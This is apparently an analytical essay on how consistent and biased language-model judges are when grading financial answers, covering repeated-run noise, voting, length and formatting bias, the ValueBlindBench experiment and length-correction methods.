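*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) suggests that a judge's consistency depends on both the model and the task. The study ran three open models three times each and measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. On a yes-or-no question about whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When the same models compared pairs of chat answers, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. A yes-or-no scale therefore helps, but it did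 not make Llama 3.1 reliable.

Newer judges score more consistently, though their consistency still drops on harder questions. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges at temperature zero and found an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 on general chat answers and 0.911 on the harder questions of JudgeBench.

There is less evidence from finance. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, report a repetition figure of 0.9874 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this is a ratio of variances over three calls, not an agreement rate. In a financial task that did not involve grading, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave models identical data and asked for yes-or-no conclusions. For three current models, two runs of the same model disagreed 12%, 15% and 20% of the time. These cases were close by design, because the returns in the samples were unpredictable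 or barely predictable. Many questions a bank would want a judge to grade are also close.

### What averaging and voting can fix

If the bank averages $n$ independent runs of a judge with a systematic bias, the expected squared error of the score is

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately, and repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, or a variance of 0.36. Suppose a judge with this much noise also gives the 400-word exporter answer one undeserved point for its headings. With one run, the mean squared error is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36, or a typical error of 1.17 points. Averaging four runs lowers the mean squared error to 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, or a typical error of 1.04 points. The three extra runs remove most of the noise but reduce the typical error by only about 10%, because the undeserved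 point remains.

In Sunkavalli's essay data, variation between runs made up only 7.8% of the total variance in scores. Differences in how harshly the judges graded made up 16.7%, and their disagreements about particular essays another 14.3%. More runs reduce only the variation between runs, so they make the estimated score more precise without removing its bias, as Sunkavalli points out.

Voting has the same limit. If each of three calls has probability $p = 0.8$ of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

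$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The increase from 80% to 89.6% depends on the judge's errors being independent across runs. If a judge always grades the same four questions in five correctly and always gets the fifth wrong, its three votes will always agree, and the majority will still be right 80% of the time.

Real judges are often close to that case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation $\rho$ between the errors of repeated calls on 419 misleading pairs of general answers. It was between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges and between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Their formula treats the chance $q$ of a correct verdict as varying from question to question:

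$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If each call is right 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$) and the correlation between calls is $\rho = 0.7$, the majority of three calls is right only about 80.5% of the time. The formula predicted the accuracy of actual votes to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent calls were typically off by 8 or 9 points.

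Majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that a judge usually gets wrong. Suppose a judge without a reference answer detects the mistake in Abigail's $3,000 lease expense on 30% of runs. A majority vote over three runs would detect it only 21.6% of the time.

Voting can still help a noisy judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the majority of three runs agreed with human labels 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more often than a single run did. But reasoning may improve agreement more for less money. In Frohn's study, switching GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning raised its kappa with humans from 0.701 to 0.760, and the cost per 1,000 calls from $3.22 to $3.95. Three votes without reasoning raised kappa only to 0.714 and would cost three times as much as one, or $9.66. The two smaller GPT-5.4 models did worse with low reasoning than with none, so reasoning also needs to be tested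 for each judge.

### What a financial benchmark should report

Grading noise that matters for a single answer can largely average out across a benchmark. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, used GPT-OSS-120B to grade 9,045 answers from each of three models, scoring every answer five times. Between 10% and 14% of the answers received different scores across runs, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

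Financial benchmarks with expert-written questions are usually small. If a judge's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, judge noise alone gives a model's average over 100 loan questions a standard deviation of 0.6/√100 = 0.06 points. For the difference between two models' averages, it is about 0.085 points, so a gap of less than roughly 0.17 points could easily come from judge noise. Averaging four runs per answer would halve that threshold. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used GPT-4o mini as its judge and found that the uncertainty from repeated grading was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models. It therefore recommends reading its ranking as broad tiers.

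A benchmark should state how many times it graded each answer, how much the scores varied, and whether the gap between two systems exceeds that variation. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) is a good example of the first two, although it uses a language model to forecast rather than to grade. It made three calls for each of 6,075 survey responses, reported that about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls, and used the mean of the three.

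The candidate model's answers also vary from run to run. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers to each question from every candidate and graded each answer three times. Variation between answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as variation between grades, so collecting new answers was a better use of the budget than extra grading. The nine grades for each question are also not independent, because each answer received three of them. *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark for quantitative finance, ran three candidate models three times. The standard deviation of their scores was below one percentage point on question answering and below 2.6 points on whether code for trading strategies would run. On the coding measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B were more than 50 points apart.

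In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 full runs of one 95-task test of AI agents produced scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Both the agent's work and the criteria that the judge wrote for each task changed between runs, so it is unknown how much of the 19-point range came from the judge.

A bank that grades a single credit memo can't average out the variation between runs over many questions. With a standard deviation of 0.6, one score has a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way, so a memo that scores 7 against a pass mark of 6.5 could fail on the next run. Grading the memo a few more times would show whether it is that close to the pass mark, and if it passes on some runs and fails on others, a credit officer should read it.

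## How judges scored short, correct investment rationales

Repeated grading won't help the 60-word exporter recommendation if the judge marks it down for brevity on every run. ValueBlindBench, published by Chang and colleagues at Blossom AI in April 2026 and revised in May, is the most direct test of this problem in finance. Its judges gave short, correct investment rationales almost the same low scores as long, wrong ones. The researchers infer a steep penalty below about 60 words, but their other results show that length alone can't fully explain the low scores.

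### The experiment

An investment rationale is the written argument for a trade. As with a loan, the outcome of a trade comes later and is a noisy measure of the quality of the decision, so a firm choosing between AI systems might ask a judge to grade the rationales instead. Chang and colleagues asked when such grades are dependable enough to report.

Four candidate models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3-235B) each made 250 decisions about allocating capital in cryptocurrency markets and explained each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the 1,000 rationales from 1 to 5 on six equally weighted dimensions: consistency between the action and the argument, appropriateness of the risk, handling of uncertainty, position size, use of information, and awareness of constraints such as available cash and borrowing limits.

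The researchers also planted 100 rationales to test the judges. Fifty were long, confident and wrong, and fifty were short and correct. The benchmark doesn't use later returns, so "correct" here must mean well reasoned on the information available. Grading all the rationales took 5,500 model calls, five per rationale, apparently three from Claude and one from each of the other two judges.

Before the experiment, the researchers recorded their predictions and the rules for interpreting the results. This practice, called preregistration, kept them from deciding what counted as a success after seeing the data. They predicted that the long, wrong rationales would score in the bottom quarter. They would conclude that the judges were sensitive to length if the short, correct rationales lost about half a point or more.

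GPT‑5.5 became available to developers on 24 April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), so the runs that used it probably date from the last week of April or later.

### Scores for the planted rationales

The table gives the combined scores of the three judges, averaged over the six dimensions.

| Rationales | Number | Mean | Median | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 4.35 | 4.50 | 4.33 to 4.61 |
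| Long, confident, wrong | 50 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.33 to 1.53 |
| Short, correct | 50 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.48 to 1.58 |

The first prediction was correct. Wrong rationales still scored low when they were long and confident in tone. The small models did worse with the wrong company names in the Portuguese commentaries.

The short, correct rationales scored 2.81 points below the ordinary ones (95% confidence interval 2.77 to 2.85), more than five times the threshold the researchers had set. They also checked whether judges gave higher scores to planted rationales from their own model family. They found a difference of 0.00 points for both groups, so they attribute the penalty to the panel as a whole.

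Chang and colleagues conclude that the judges could not reliably tell correct from incorrect reasoning when the correct reasoning was short. The last column suggests a slightly milder conclusion. Three-quarters of the short, correct rationales scored at least 1.48, and three-quarters of the long, wrong ones scored no more than 1.53, so a firm that only ranked the planted rationales would often put the correct one ahead. But the average difference is a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Any sensible pass mark would fail both groups, so a bank that used one to screen credit memos would reject concise, sound memos along with the bad ones.

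### Whether length explains the gap

Among the ordinary rationales, length and score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.077. If the judges had rewarded every extra word, the correlation would probably have been clearly positive. Chang and colleagues therefore infer that length makes no difference above roughly 60 tokens (words separated by spaces), but that scores collapse below that threshold. The short exporter recommendation would be right at the threshold.

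The trouble with this inference is that many ordinary rationales were short too. Of Gemini's 250, 211 fell below 60 words, or 84.4%. GPT-5.5 wrote seven that short, and Claude and Qwen3 wrote none. That makes 218 short rationales among the 1,000. If they had scored 1.54 on average, as the planted ones did, the other 782 would have needed an average of

$$\frac{1000 \times 4.35 - 218 \times 1.54}{782} \approx 5.13$$

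on a scale that stops at 5.

The candidates' averages give a tighter limit on how much brevity lowered scores. Gemini's mean score was within 0.03 points of both GPT-5.5's and Qwen3's. The overall mean was 4.35, so these three must have averaged at least about 4.1, even if Claude scored 5 every time. Gemini's 39 longer rationales could have scored at most 5 each, so its short ones averaged at least 3.9. Being under 60 words can therefore have lowered the short rationales' scores by at most about 1.1 points on average. If the planted rationales deserved an ordinary score, at least 1.7 points of their 2.81-point deficit came from something other than length.

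This does not rule out a smaller length penalty. Gemini's reasoning might have been better than its rivals', and a penalty of about half a point might have lowered its scores to their level. The planted rationales may also have been much shorter than Gemini's. Judges could reasonably treat a 12-word rationale very differently from a 55-word one, though both fall below the 60-word threshold. In that case, scores might drop sharply at some length well below 60 words.

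### Whether the rubric asked for more than a short answer contained

The rubric could also explain the scores. Suppose a model writes, "Keep the Bitcoin position unchanged. The trend is weak and volatility is rising, so buying more would add risk without a clear reward." A portfolio manager might be satisfied with this rationale, but it doesn't mention how much cash is available, how close the portfolio is to its borrowing limit, or what would change the decision. A judge that applied the six dimensions literally would mark it down for these omissions, regardless of its length.

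Missing coverage would explain low scores on some dimensions. It is harder to see how it explains low scores on nearly all of them. A rationale that scored 5 on one dimension and the minimum of 1 on the other five would average

$$\frac{5 + 5 \times 1}{6} \approx 1.67$$

which is already above the 1.54 that the short, correct rationales received. The judges therefore can't typically have given full marks on even one dimension, although a correct decision with a valid reason ought to do well on whether the action fits the argument. Perhaps the planted rationales were so bare that they barely contained an argument. Or the judges may have formed a poor overall impression and let it lower every score.

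Chang and colleagues list three things that the judges might have rewarded: the style of an investment memo, complete coverage of the rubric, and a particular style of reasoning. They say they can't fully distinguish these with their data, and that the benchmark "cannot yet separate substance from rhetorical coverage".

A result from outside finance makes the coverage explanation more plausible. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. Each model worked at three levels of reasoning effort, which made six judges. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. However, comparing the two models gives evidence against a strong preference for length itself.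 Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's overall, but the two models' average scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. With both at high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and outscored Claude's, which averaged 538, by 0.055.

Lin argues that better answers to a given question tend to be longer because they meet more of the criteria, and that a wordier style alone does not raise the score. However, the comparison between styles covers only two models, and if Claude's answers were slightly worse in substance, a small reward for length could have hidden the difference. No human marked the answers. Norman and colleagues also found very little length bias in pairwise grading of general chat answers, below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

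Researchers could determine whether judges penalise short, correct investment rationales for brevity or for omissions by rewriting each one in two ways. The first version would add 100 words of padding and no new considerations. The second would stay under 60 words but touch on all six dimensions, for example by adding "cash covers the position, no borrowing, sell if the price falls 10%". If the padding raised the score, the judges were penalising brevity, and if the compact version did, they were penalising omissions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) made a similar comparison in a general test, using answers with extra words and answers with content cut off.

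Chang and colleagues plan to adjust scores for length in the next version of their rubric and to rerun the test with rationales of matched length. The rerun should be informative, but the adjustment could do harm if short rationales scored lower because they covered fewer points. It would also raise the scores of short rationales that leave out a serious risk. A firm with a coverage problem could more simply decide which points a rationale must address, tell the candidate models, and drop the other points from the rubric.

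### Agreement, rankings and the rule for publishing a claim

The penalty for short, correct rationales showed up only in the scores for the planted rationales, not in the judges' agreement. Their overall weighted kappa was 0.72, well above the researchers' threshold, because all three judges marked down short rationales and so agreed with one another.

ValueBlindBench has a fixed procedure for deciding which claims can be made, and the first step is to check agreement. A weighted kappa of at least 0.4 allows a claim to be published as a finding, a value between 0.2 and 0.4 allows only a remark about the method, and a lower value allows no claim. Five of the six dimensions passed, with values from 0.60 for the use of information to 0.94 for whether the action fits the argument. Constraint awareness scored 0.2022, which allows only a remark about the method. The lower end of its confidence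 interval is 0.179, so a stricter rule based on that figure would have ruled out any claim about the dimension. The researchers reported this but kept to the rule they had registered.

The second step tests whether a ranking stays the same when the sample of decisions changes and when each judge is removed in turn. Claude ranked first in all 1,000 random resamples of the decisions and with each of the three judges alone. The order of the other three systems depended on the judge. When Claude was removed from the panel of judges, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.2 with the original. Because the same system stayed first, that value means the other three reversed order. The reversal is less significant than it sounds, since at most 0.027 points had separated them. A fourth judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored Qwen3 and Gemini 0.04 points apart, a difference too small to distinguish from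 zero.

A single judge would also have made the results look more decisive. Across 36 comparisons, one for each pair of candidates on each dimension, the panel's scores showed 20 statistically significant differences and Claude's alone showed 27. Only 18 of Claude's 27 matched the panel's.

The third step examines the planted rationales, and the results of all three steps determine which claims can be made. Claude can be described as ranking first, but only with the qualification that the rubric rewards coverage as well as substance. It can't be called the best investor, nor can it be claimed that a terse but adequate system would receive a fair score. No claim is made about the order of Qwen3 and Gemini.

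The qualification on Claude's lead is reasonable, but the 60-word threshold can't explain the whole lead, because Qwen3 also wrote no rationale that short and Claude still beat it. The planted rationales are probably the part of the procedure most worth copying. A bank could spend a day or two writing a few dozen short, sound credit memos and some long, flawed ones to test its own judge.

### Rewriting one dimension in numbers

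Chang and colleagues suspected that the judges' scores for constraint awareness differed because the score descriptions were vague. A description such as "considers constraints" doesn't specify how much consideration is enough. They rewrote the descriptions for this dimension but not for the other five. To score 5 under the new version, a rationale had to show the arithmetic, for instance that $10,000 in cash less a $3,000 purchase leaves $7,000, and that the resulting exposure and borrowing stay within their limits.

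GPT-5.5 then graded 120 of the rationales again. The average score for constraint awareness fell by 0.42 points, and the standard deviation rose from 0.60 to 0.81, so the new descriptions separated good rationales from poor ones more clearly. Claude had scored highest on this dimension under the vague wording, but Qwen3 came first under the numerical wording, followed by Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The researchers conclude that Claude's lead had come partly from discussing constraints in words without checking the figures.

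The evidence here is weaker than for the planted rationales. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and some of the rationales it graded were its own. Results from one judge also can't show whether the new wording would improve agreement between judges, which was the original problem. DeepSeek did score Qwen3 0.45 points above Gemini on this dimension under the old wording. That supports the idea that Qwen3 handled constraints better than Gemini, but it provides little evidence about Claude. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026), by the same group, reports that rubric wording can also change the labels models assign on a financial task with known correct labels.

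Numerical descriptions might raise or lower the scores of short answers. They demand more content, but a calculation takes up less space than a paragraph about prudence, and the writer of the answer knows exactly what the judge will look for. Scoring the 50 short, correct rationales under the new version would help show which effect is stronger.

### How far the results apply

All the decisions concern cryptocurrencies, and Chang and colleagues call any extension to other assets their strongest unsupported generalisation. The candidates worked from the state of the market, with no company accounts to analyse, so the task differs from writing a research report on a share and differs even more from assessing a loan to an exporter. Because the decisions used historical prices, the researchers checked whether the models might be recalling what happened next from their training data. Scores for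 decisions set after that data ended differed from the others by only 0.009 points.

The judges also came from the same three model families as three of the four candidates. This matters little for first place, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini each ranked Claude above themselves, but it could matter more for the close contest below first place. The researchers recommend including at least one judge unrelated to any candidate.

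A larger gap is the absence of human experts. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that, until the returns are known, an investment committee is not a source of truth either, because its members disagree and may also reward a polished memo and mark down a terse one. Payzun and colleagues disagree for high-risk financial uses, where they want judges calibrated against human-rated examples and want specialists to check the judges periodically.

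To test whether a competent reader would find the short rationales adequate, a few portfolio managers could read all 50 in an afternoon and score them. Chang and colleagues are right that experts can't say in advance which trade will make money, but the managers wouldn't need to know that to judge whether a rationale is adequate. If they also scored the rationales near 1.5, the judges would be applying a professional standard, and "correct" would be too generous a label for the planted rationales. If the managers gave them a 4, the problem would be with the judges or the rubric.

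The rewriting experiment is still possible with at least one of the original judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says the model will remain available until at least 17 February 2027.

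## Length and formatting effects across judge models, and how to correct them

The short, correct rationales in ValueBlindBench may have scored badly because they were short or because they left things out. Every claim about length bias has this ambiguity, because longer answers often contain more substance and a judge that prefers them may be grading correctly. A preference for the longer answer is a bias only when both answers have the same substance.

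The 400-word exporter answer adds only company history, a definition and headings to the 60-word one. Suppose a third answer, also 400 words long, uses the extra space to point out that the large foreign buyer can cancel its contract in June. A credit officer would want to know that before renewing the credit line for twelve months. A judge should therefore score this answer, but not the padded one, above the 60-word answer. A researcher who looks only at word counts and scores can't tell whether a judge gave a longer answer a higher score for useful information or for padding.

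### Ways of testing for length bias

The most direct test of length bias is to pad an answer and ask the judge to compare it with the original. But padding usually changes the quality of an answer as well as its length. A definition of a credit line is useless to a credit officer but helpful to a trainee, and a model that writes the padding may introduce mistakes or clumsy sentences that deserve a lower score.

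In a truncation test, the researcher cuts a complete answer short and checks that the judge prefers the full version. Cutting removes content as well as length, so this tests whether the judge notices missing content, but a judge that always chose the longer answer would also get a perfect score.

Researchers test whether formatting affects a judge by rewriting an answer with headings, bullet points or bold text. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites by GPT-4 and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. In one example, a plain explanation of night and day gains a heading, bold type and emojis. If a judge prefers the new version, any of these changes could be the reason.

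Some studies skip the rewriting and test whether length correlates with verdicts in answers that models wrote naturally. This takes little work and uses realistic answers, but better models may write more. A correlation could therefore come from quality, and a length bias could go undetected if a difference in quality offsets it.

A fifth design, used by the benchmark RM-Bench, starts from a correct answer and an incorrect one and varies how elaborate each is. A judge that switches to the incorrect answer when that answer becomes more elaborate has clearly made an error. The design needs questions with an objectively right answer, which rules out many of the questions a bank would put to a judge.

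### Two studies of the same five judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested how five judges responded to padding, truncation and formatting changes. The tests ran between April and June 2025 and did not cover finance. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge should score near 0.

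Norman and colleagues also included all five models among the 21 judges they tested in March and April 2026. They measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on 2,391 natural comparisons from MT-Bench. The table shows both sets of results.

| Judge | Padding score | Formatting score | Chose complete answer over truncated one | Correlation of length and verdict, natural answers |
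|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% | 0.0035 |

The first study suggests that Llama has a strong bias towards padded answers and Claude has a mild bias against them. In the second study, all five judges' correlations are close to zero, and Claude's is the highest. This disagreement must come mostly from how the studies measured bias, because the choice of judges can't explain it.

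Llama's padding score of +0.44 means that, across 50 pairs, it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. With so few pairs, the margin of error is up to about 0.28 either way, so Claude's score could easily be due to chance, but Llama's probably isn't.

Another problem is that in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik sensibly scored these pairs by actual length, but the longer answer in each was the original, which had no padding. These pairs can add at most 0.32 to a judge's score, so they could account for all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24, but not all of the scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

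The correlations, by contrast, are too small. If better answers tend to be longer, as Lin argued from the Taiwanese examination answers, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation on natural answers. With 2,391 comparisons, a correlation would have a standard error of about 0.02 from chance alone, yet all 21 values are below 0.011 and 17 are below 0.005. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so one possible explanation is that the calculation swapped the verdicts without reversing the sign of the length difference, which would cancel any length effect.

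Norman and colleagues conclude that length has become a much smaller practical concern over two generations of models. They limit this conclusion to their own setting, which used one pairwise prompt and suppressed the judges' reasoning where possible. I think the result is weak evidence against a large length effect in ordinary comparisons. It is almost no evidence about padding, because the study never varied length while holding substance fixed.

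### Why the effect depends on the answers and the task

The same length bias can look large in a padding test and negligible in a study of natural answers. The two answers in a padding test have the same substance, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict, whereas natural answers usually differ in quality as well. Suppose a judge's length bias adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer. If the two answers are equally good, the longer one's chance of winning rises from 50% to 69%. If the longer answer is much better and would have won 95% of the time without the bias, its chance rises only to about 98%.

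*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern across a range of biases, with larger effects where answers were close in quality than on factual questions. When a bank compares two leading models on loan recommendations, the answers are likely to be close in quality, because both models will usually give sensible ones.

Comparing judges' scores with human scores can help separate the effect of length from that of quality. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted answers to general questions into five groups by length and compared scores from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 with those from people. The paper's introduction reports no significant length bias in these judges, but its detailed results and conclusion say they favour longer answers. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, scores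 rose with length, more steeply for the judges than for people. On the other two question sets, Claude 3.5's scores also rose with length. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave similar average scores across lengths, but gave fewer very low scores to long answers.

The detailed results are the better guide, so this study counts as evidence for a length preference. But part of the gap may come from the instructions. The human graders had to check answers for excessive redundancy, while the judge instructions printed in the paper cover informativeness but not redundancy. A judge that followed them would have had little reason to mark down a long-winded answer.

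The direction of the length effect can also change with the task. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports results from the company's own benchmark of 22 content tasks. The answers its judges picked were shorter on average than the rejected ones in 17 tasks and longer in five. For translation, the picked answers averaged 1,150 tokens and the rejected ones 1,699. For the analysis of S-1 filings, which companies submit in the United States before selling shares to the public, the picked answers averaged 2,610 tokens and the rejected ones 1,669.

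These are natural answers, so the S-1 result may only mean that a thorough analysis of a filing takes more words than a thin one. Token counts can also include reasoning that the judge never sees. But the figures show why a bank shouldn't reuse one task's length correction on another.

The clearest evidence that length and formatting still affect recent judges comes from RM-Bench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) reports that ordinary generative judges lost 8.7 to 19.2 percentage points of accuracy on this benchmark when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Answer quality can't explain this loss, because the elaborate answer was wrong.

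### Formatting and tone

In *Judging the Judges*, formatting had a larger effect than padding on all of the five judges except Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge compared 50 answers in plain prose with versions of the same content in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each pair appeared in both orders, and position bias in a separate test was at most 0.04, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's formatting score of +0.76 can't come from a tendency to pick the first answer.

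The preference also varied by subject, with only ten questions in each.

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.35 | +0.25 | +0.95 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.80 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.45 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

Financial answers resemble the first two rows more than the third. On mathematics, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version every time.

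Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read, so some preference for them might be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs without knowing which version would come first. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges other than GPT-4o preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. The two readers agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give, so for people the choice seems close to a matter of taste. Two readers, one of them the paper's author, are too few to establish how large the gap between people and judges is.

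*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from human preferences instead of a list of suspected biases. The researchers collected cases where judges disagreed with people and looked for features of the answers that might explain the disagreement. They then took cases where the judge and people agreed, rewrote the answers to add each feature, and recorded how often the verdict changed.

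EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives the main figures from the November version. On average, rewriting as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts, focusing on implementation reversed 19.6%, and using a professional tone reversed 15.4%. Technical jargon reversed 8.3%, and a narrative structure reversed 7.9%. For GPT-4o, the list format reversed 39.4% of verdicts, and a change of length reversed 36.6% in a separate set of cases.

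GPT-4o looks almost neutral in one study and badly biased in the other, and differences in how the answers were rewritten probably explain much of this gap. Turning prose into markdown can leave the words almost unchanged, but asking for a "comprehensive list" can lead the rewriting model to add items, and asking for a focus on implementation changes the content. For the exporter, such a rewrite might add steps for arranging the credit insurance, which a bank could find useful. Reversal rates also include verdicts that would have changed on a repeat run. Yagubyan's GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of about 13% with no rewriting, so a reversal rate of 8% for jargon may reflect little or no bias, but 39.4% is too high to be only noise.

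Tone has received less attention than length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness and sentiment among the 12 biases it tests, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong judge at its release, was still highly susceptible to several of them. In finance, the closest evidence comes from models that make decisions rather than grade answers. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) gave 11 models pairs of cases that differed only in details that shouldn't matter. Changes in framing language reversed 20.4% of the financial decisions, and changes in an analyst's credentials reversed 22.6%. Almost no decisions changed in education, customer service and criminal justice. If judges react the same way, a credit memo could gain points by describing a 40% dependence on one buyer as "a deep strategic relationship".

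### Instructions, formatting changes and longer prompts

The easiest correction is to tell the judge to ignore length. MT-Bench's pairwise template has included this instruction since 2023, with mixed early results. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and inserted a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. Such an instruction seems to depend on the judge's ability to recognise padding.

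The instruction "ignore length" is also a poor description of what a bank wants, because a judge could follow it by treating the warning about the June cancellation as extra length. It would be safer to tell the judge to give no credit for repetition, background or definitions, and to give credit for each additional risk that could change the decision.

Formatting is easier to deal with because a program can remove it before the judge sees the answers. Soumik recommends either doing this or instructing the judge to disregard formatting. Stripping headings and bold text is usually harmless, but a table of interest cover over five years may turn into a string of numbers that is hard to follow. Converting every answer to the same simple layout but keeping the tables would avoid that.

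More elaborate prompts had mixed effects. *Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. In the strategy that worked best on ordinary answers, the judge scored five qualities and reasoned step by step. The comparison was then repeated with the answers swapped, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. The table compares this strategy with the plain prompt, using human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

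| Judge | Agreement with people: plain prompt | Combined strategy | Padding score: plain prompt | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |

Agreement with people rose substantially for three judges, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement in the study at about a fifteenth of the cost of Claude. But four of the five judges also shifted towards the padded answers. The five qualities included completeness and depth of reasoning, and a padded answer has more text that seems to satisfy both. Comparing the judges with people wouldn't reveal this shift if those people also liked longer answers.

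Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also raised GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.26. No strategy reduced the preference for longer answers across all the judges.

The best strategy also depended on the kind of error. The LLMBar test pairs a clearly better answer with one that has superficial appeal, which is close to the situation a bank worries about. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on this test from 74.0% to 87.0%. The combined strategy lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because it requires a judge to declare a tie if its verdict changes when the answers are swapped, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better.

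Giving the judge a reference answer or a checklist, when one is available, works better than any of these prompts. The RM-Bench tests in *To Jev or Not to Jev* included small decision models, which choose between options instead of writing out a judgment. Kev-4B lost 26.0 points when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Scoring each answer separately cut the loss to 12.2 points, and a reference answer eliminated it. For pplx-decider, another of these models, a checklist cut the loss from 23.3 points to 9.6. A checklist is more realistic for the exporter's loan, which has no single reference answer.

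### Comparing answers of equal length

A bank can also remove length from the comparison by asking every candidate model for a recommendation of 150 to 200 words. This changes the task but may suit a bank that wants short memos anyway. The judge can then fairly mark down a candidate that leaves out the June cancellation to stay within the limit, because it should have cut something less important.

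Alternatively, the bank could let the candidates write at any length and compare only pairs of answers that are about equally long. This needs no new answers, but it discards data, and the remaining pairs may not be typical. Two answers are most likely to differ in length when one candidate has noticed a complication that the other missed, so dropping those pairs removes some of the best evidence about which candidate is better.

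### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Regression keeps all the questions and estimates what would have happened at equal length. The best-known version comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each candidate's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). Their formula for the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on question $x$ is

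$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

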